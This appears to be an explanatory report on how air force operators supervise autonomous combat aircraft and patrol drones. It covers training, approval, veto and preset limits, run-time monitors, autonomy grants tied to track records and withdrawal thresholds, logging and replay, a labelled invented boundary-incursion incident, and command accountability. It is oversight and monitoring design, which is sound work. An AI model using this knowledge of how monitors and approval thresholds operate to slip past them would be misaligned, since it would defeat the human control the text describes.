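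Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force until 2025, argues that operators should learn mainly in simulators, because they can complete many more trials there. Crews sit in simulated cockpits and fight a battle together. In those simulations, he said, the side with collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) wins decisively and loses no crewed fighters. He also wants CCA at Red Flag, the service's main air combat exercise, but worries that the force might use early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat" (Defense News, 2026).

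Simulated victories are weak evidence that operators supervise well, since a strong agent can win despite poor supervision. In Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), Kendall also suggests using intensive simulation to check which decisions operators make and whether their interventions were necessary. Instructors could present 40 surprising manoeuvres, 10 of them faults, and score separately how many faults the trainee stops and how many useful actions she allows. If every surprise in the course were a fault, she would learn to stop them all. With separate scores, a trainee who did this would get 100 percent on faults and zero on useful actions.

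Software updates will make this training go out of date sooner. Kendall recalled a flight in an AI-controlled F-16 whose testers collected data, ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight before flying again the next day. That pace suits a test team, but an operational squadron would need to know each morning which behaviours had changed, and to practise working with the important ones before flying.

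RAND has proposed short certificates that airmen could accumulate to build AI skills, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes a plan by Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, to work on certification programmes, log every AI use in a registry and record lessons learned. These measures can teach general competence, but an operator also has to learn how a particular policy behaves.

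### What officials and experts said about trust

In September 2026, Defense One's *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) linked airmen's comfort with agents to new doctrine, training and permissions. At an Air Force conference that month, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons, said that an airman's trust in a counter-drone system becomes crucial when only seconds remain. Barrett's *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026) reports that he expects people to begin "in the loop" and eventually to start the process and then stand outside it. Hiatt has an interest in selling such systems, and his argument is based on how reliably the weapon works, so it is less relevant to a policy's choice of target.

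Too little trust may not be the obstacle among the crews Kendall met, although these discussions mostly treat it as one. When he asked a group developing CCA tactics why there was so little resistance, a young pilot replied that the aircraft would save their lives. Pilots who expect this may be too willing to excuse the aircraft's mistakes.

Keeping a human in the loop did not prevent the Patriot air-defence system from shooting down friendly aircraft in a series of incidents. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* attributes these to excessive trust, which made Patriot in effect a fully autonomous weapon. An analysis of friendly-fire incidents involving such air-defence systems also identified inadequate training, poor understanding of the system and too little time to deliberate.

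### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

| Form of supervision | How it works | What it demands | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The system waits until the operator agrees | Time for every action | Approval becomes a habit, or comes too late |
| Veto | The system acts unless the operator stops it | Constant attention and a reaction within seconds | The operator misses an action or needs too long to judge it |
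| Limits set beforehand | The system acts freely within an area and a list of permitted actions | Planning before the mission, then attention to exceptions | The system makes a bad choice that the limits allow |

Suppose each aircraft proposes one action every five minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to check it. With ten aircraft, approvals would take all her time. Even with five, they would take half of it, and some aircraft would have to wait while she checked another's proposal.

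Under a veto, an action does not wait for the operator to check it. If six aircraft each start an action every five minutes, at random times, about 16 percent of actions will begin less than ten seconds after another aircraft's. An operator who needs ten seconds per check will sometimes still be checking one action when another begins.

Limits set beforehand allow one person to supervise many more aircraft. Search says he could land one drone with a joystick but might manage hundreds of patrols in fixed areas. Run-time assurance, the separate monitor that overrides a policy near a boundary, must enforce these limits because an operator with hundreds of aircraft cannot watch every boundary.

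One aircraft can combine all three. The U.S. Air Force has described "flexible autonomy", in which control of individual functions shifts between airmen and the system as circumstances change. The armed patrol drone might choose its own altitude within limits, let the operator veto a change of route, and wait for approval before firing. Search likewise expects agents one day to handle a whole flight except selecting targets and using weapons.

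### Widening authority as evidence accumulates

A unit can start by requiring approval for the system's actions, then relax that requirement for one kind of action at a time. Companies that use AI agents for computer security face a similar choice, and *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* recommends granting more autonomy only with a documented track record, explicit limits, a stated reason and the approval of a named person. Each grant has an expiry date, and if nobody renews it, the agent again needs approval before acting.

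The patrol drone's track record should count good outcomes rather than operator approvals, because an operator who trusts the drone too much will approve its mistakes. Reviewers could check 300 proposed routes against the wind, boundaries and traffic at the time. If none was faulty, the true fault rate in those conditions is probably below 1 percent, and the unit might let the drone fly routes over empty ground without prior approval, unless an operator vetoes them. If reviewers found two faulty routes, they would need to check about 630 in total to support the same claim. The unit should still require approval in crowded airspace, where it has no such record.

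Once operators stop approving every route, the unit no longer has a record of their judgement on each one, so it needs to review a random sample of flights. If the fault rate rises to 4 percent, reviewing 50 flights a week gives the unit an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one fault in a given week. The sample must include uneventful flights, since operators may have overlooked errors in them.

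### What to log

A useful log lets an investigator work out what inputs the policy received, what action it chose and what the operator could have known. Contracts need to secure access to the log in advance.

| Record | Details to keep | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The exact inputs to the policy, with map and boundary versions | Did the policy act on wrong data? |
| Action | The command and the aircraft's response | Was the choice bad, or did the controls fail? |
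| Alternatives | Other available actions and their values or probabilities | How close was the decision, and what counted in it? |
| Model version | The network, software, processor type and any random numbers used | Can an engineer reproduce the choice? |
| Operator input | What the screen showed, and when each command left and arrived | What could the operator have done? |
| Overrides | Who or what intervened, and the situation at that moment | Was the intervention necessary? |

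Numerical readings take little space. Fifty of them, recorded ten times a second at four bytes each, fill about 7 megabytes an hour. Video at 5 megabits a second fills more than 2 gigabytes an hour and may still be inadequate, because compression can remove details that affected the network. The drone could store compressed video throughout and keep the exact images for a few seconds around each change of route.

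Each recorded value also needs a label showing whether the policy used it to choose the action or a separate network only estimated it.

### Replaying an event and reviewing it

An engineer should replay an event in stages, so that a difference at any stage points to a particular problem:

1. Feed the recorded observations to the stored model and compare its output with the recorded action. If they differ, the engineer may have the wrong version or be missing an input.
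2. Recreate the situation in the simulator and let the policy fly. If the aircraft departs from its recorded path, the simulator lacks something that mattered.
3. Change one suspected cause, such as the wind or a sensor reading, and repeat the run many times.
4. If the operator intervened, remove the intervention and see what the policy would probably have done next.

The last step matters because an override prevents anyone from seeing the outcome of the original decision. Once Search had commanded a new heading, a simulation could only estimate where the original turn would have led.

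The review should begin before anyone sees the replay. The operator writes down what she saw, what she expected and why she acted, so that seeing the log does not change her memory. Reviewers who were not involved then watch the event up to the decisive moment and record what they think the drone should do. This prediction step comes from the after-action procedure that helped people find more flaws in a StarCraft II agent. The group compares the predictions with the replay and decides whether the surprise was useful or came from a problem with the policy, its data, the controls, the display or the operator. Finally, the group names a person responsible for each correction.

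Reviewers should apply the same procedure to some unexpected actions that turned out well. A drone that safely cuts a corner in calm air may have found a better route or just been lucky.

### When to withdraw authority

The guide to security agents suggests reviewing an agent's autonomy if people have to undo two of its actions in a quarter. A unit can set its own threshold by comparing the fault rate it accepts with the rate it fears. Suppose it accepts 1 percent and reviews 100 actions a week. At that rate, four or more faults would occur by chance in about one week out of 50. If the true rate had risen to 5 percent, this would happen in about three weeks out of four. Four faults in a week is therefore a reasonable trigger for requiring human approval of the agent's actions again.

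After even a single serious event, such as a near-collision or an attack on the wrong target, the unit should suspend the relevant authority immediately and decide afterwards whether the cause affects other tasks. Retraining, a new sensor, an unfamiliar enemy tactic or a replay that fails to reproduce the action should lead to retesting even if nothing has gone wrong, because each weakens the evidence that justified the authority.

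### An invented incident

Headquarters closes one corner of the patrol drone's area. The drone is allowed to choose its route while the operator holds a veto. It flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:31:50 | Ground station | Shows the new boundary on the operator's map |
| 14:31:52 | Ground station | Sends the boundary to the drone; receives no acknowledgement |
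| 14:32:13 | Drone | Uses the old boundary; values the original route at 10 and a detour at 6; boundary penalty 0 for both |
| 14:32:14 | Display | Shows the original route crossing the closed corner |
| 14:32:19 | Operator | Commands the drone to hover |
| 14:32:21 | Drone | Enters the closed corner |
| 14:32:22 | Drone | Receives the command and brakes, stopping 70 metres inside |

The operator reports that the drone ignored the closure, which is a reasonable conclusion from what she saw on her screen. In response, an engineer might raise the penalty for entering closed airspace and retrain the policy.

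The recorded values suggest a different cause. Entering closed airspace carries a penalty of 50 points, but the drone's estimates did not include it. Either the drone lacked the new boundary or it had the boundary and failed to use it. The recorded observations contain the old boundary, so the drone lacked the new one. The run-time monitor read the boundary from the same file, so it did not intervene.

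The replay confirms this. The stored model again chooses the original route when given the recorded inputs, and it assigns that route the same value. When the engineer changes only the boundary, the value of that route falls to about −40, and the drone takes the detour in all 200 runs with varied wind.

The investigators then ask whether the operator should have stopped the drone. It needs 50 metres to brake to a hover. At full speed, it was that far from the boundary 2.5 seconds before crossing, so braking had to begin by 14:32:18.5. Her command took three seconds to arrive, so she would have had to send it within 1.5 seconds of seeing the route. That is too little time to notice and understand the problem.

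The audit found that the ground station displayed a boundary the drone had not received, and that the drone was allowed to fly near a changed boundary before it had confirmed the update. The unit again requires approval for route choices near changed boundaries. Engineers change the display to show which boundary the drone holds, and make the drone stay clear of a changed area until it acknowledges the update. They test the correction with 59 deliberate link failures and accept it only if it works every time, which would put its failure rate below about 5 percent. They do not retrain the policy, because retraining would change its behaviour elsewhere without fixing the fault.

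### Who answers for the decision

The operator in this incident had the authority to stop the drone but no realistic chance to do so. Blaming her would be unfair and would teach other operators to stop every unfamiliar route. Search argues that guidance must define operators' responsibility as conditions change, because otherwise operators will have no reason to trust these systems or take responsibility for them.

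A commentator in War on the Rocks places the responsibility higher up, with commanders. He argues that they must own every authority and risk because an AI agent, unlike a person who accepts a position, does not become answerable for what it does. His experience comes from agents he runs at home as a hobby, but the argument does not depend on it. The person who decided to let the drone choose its route can explain that decision, even if nobody can explain each turn.

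The commander needed to know how often the policy failed, in which conditions testers had tried it and whether the operator had time to intervene. She did not need to know how its weights produced a particular turn, so not understanding that does not excuse her. If she knew that the link often failed in that valley and still allowed free route choice, she should answer for that decision. If maintainers knew and did not tell her, or the supplier concealed the fault in the display, much of the responsibility moves to them.

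Civil aviation divides the work similarly. ASTM, a standards body, explains that the manufacturer designs and tests an aircraft, while the airline must decide how to fit the aircraft into its operations and develop procedures and training for using it safely. An air force that buys a well-tested policy still has to make sure its own crews can supervise it.

Some failures will occur even when nobody has been negligent. A commander who accepts a 1 percent chance of a wrong route may eventually get one. She should still have to explain why she considered the risk acceptable, repair what can be repaired and reconsider the permission. Whether anyone deserves punishment is a separate question that depends on what that person knew and on the applicable law. The security guide recommends recording the accountable person's name and title, and the harm that could still occur despite the safeguards,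 so that the duty passes to a successor.

Kendall's view makes this record more important. He says that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, and people are confident of that, they should "let the AI do it". Even if the system makes fewer mistakes, someone has to judge whether the evidence covers the mission at hand. After a wrongful death, an investigator should be able to find out who made that judgement and on what evidence.
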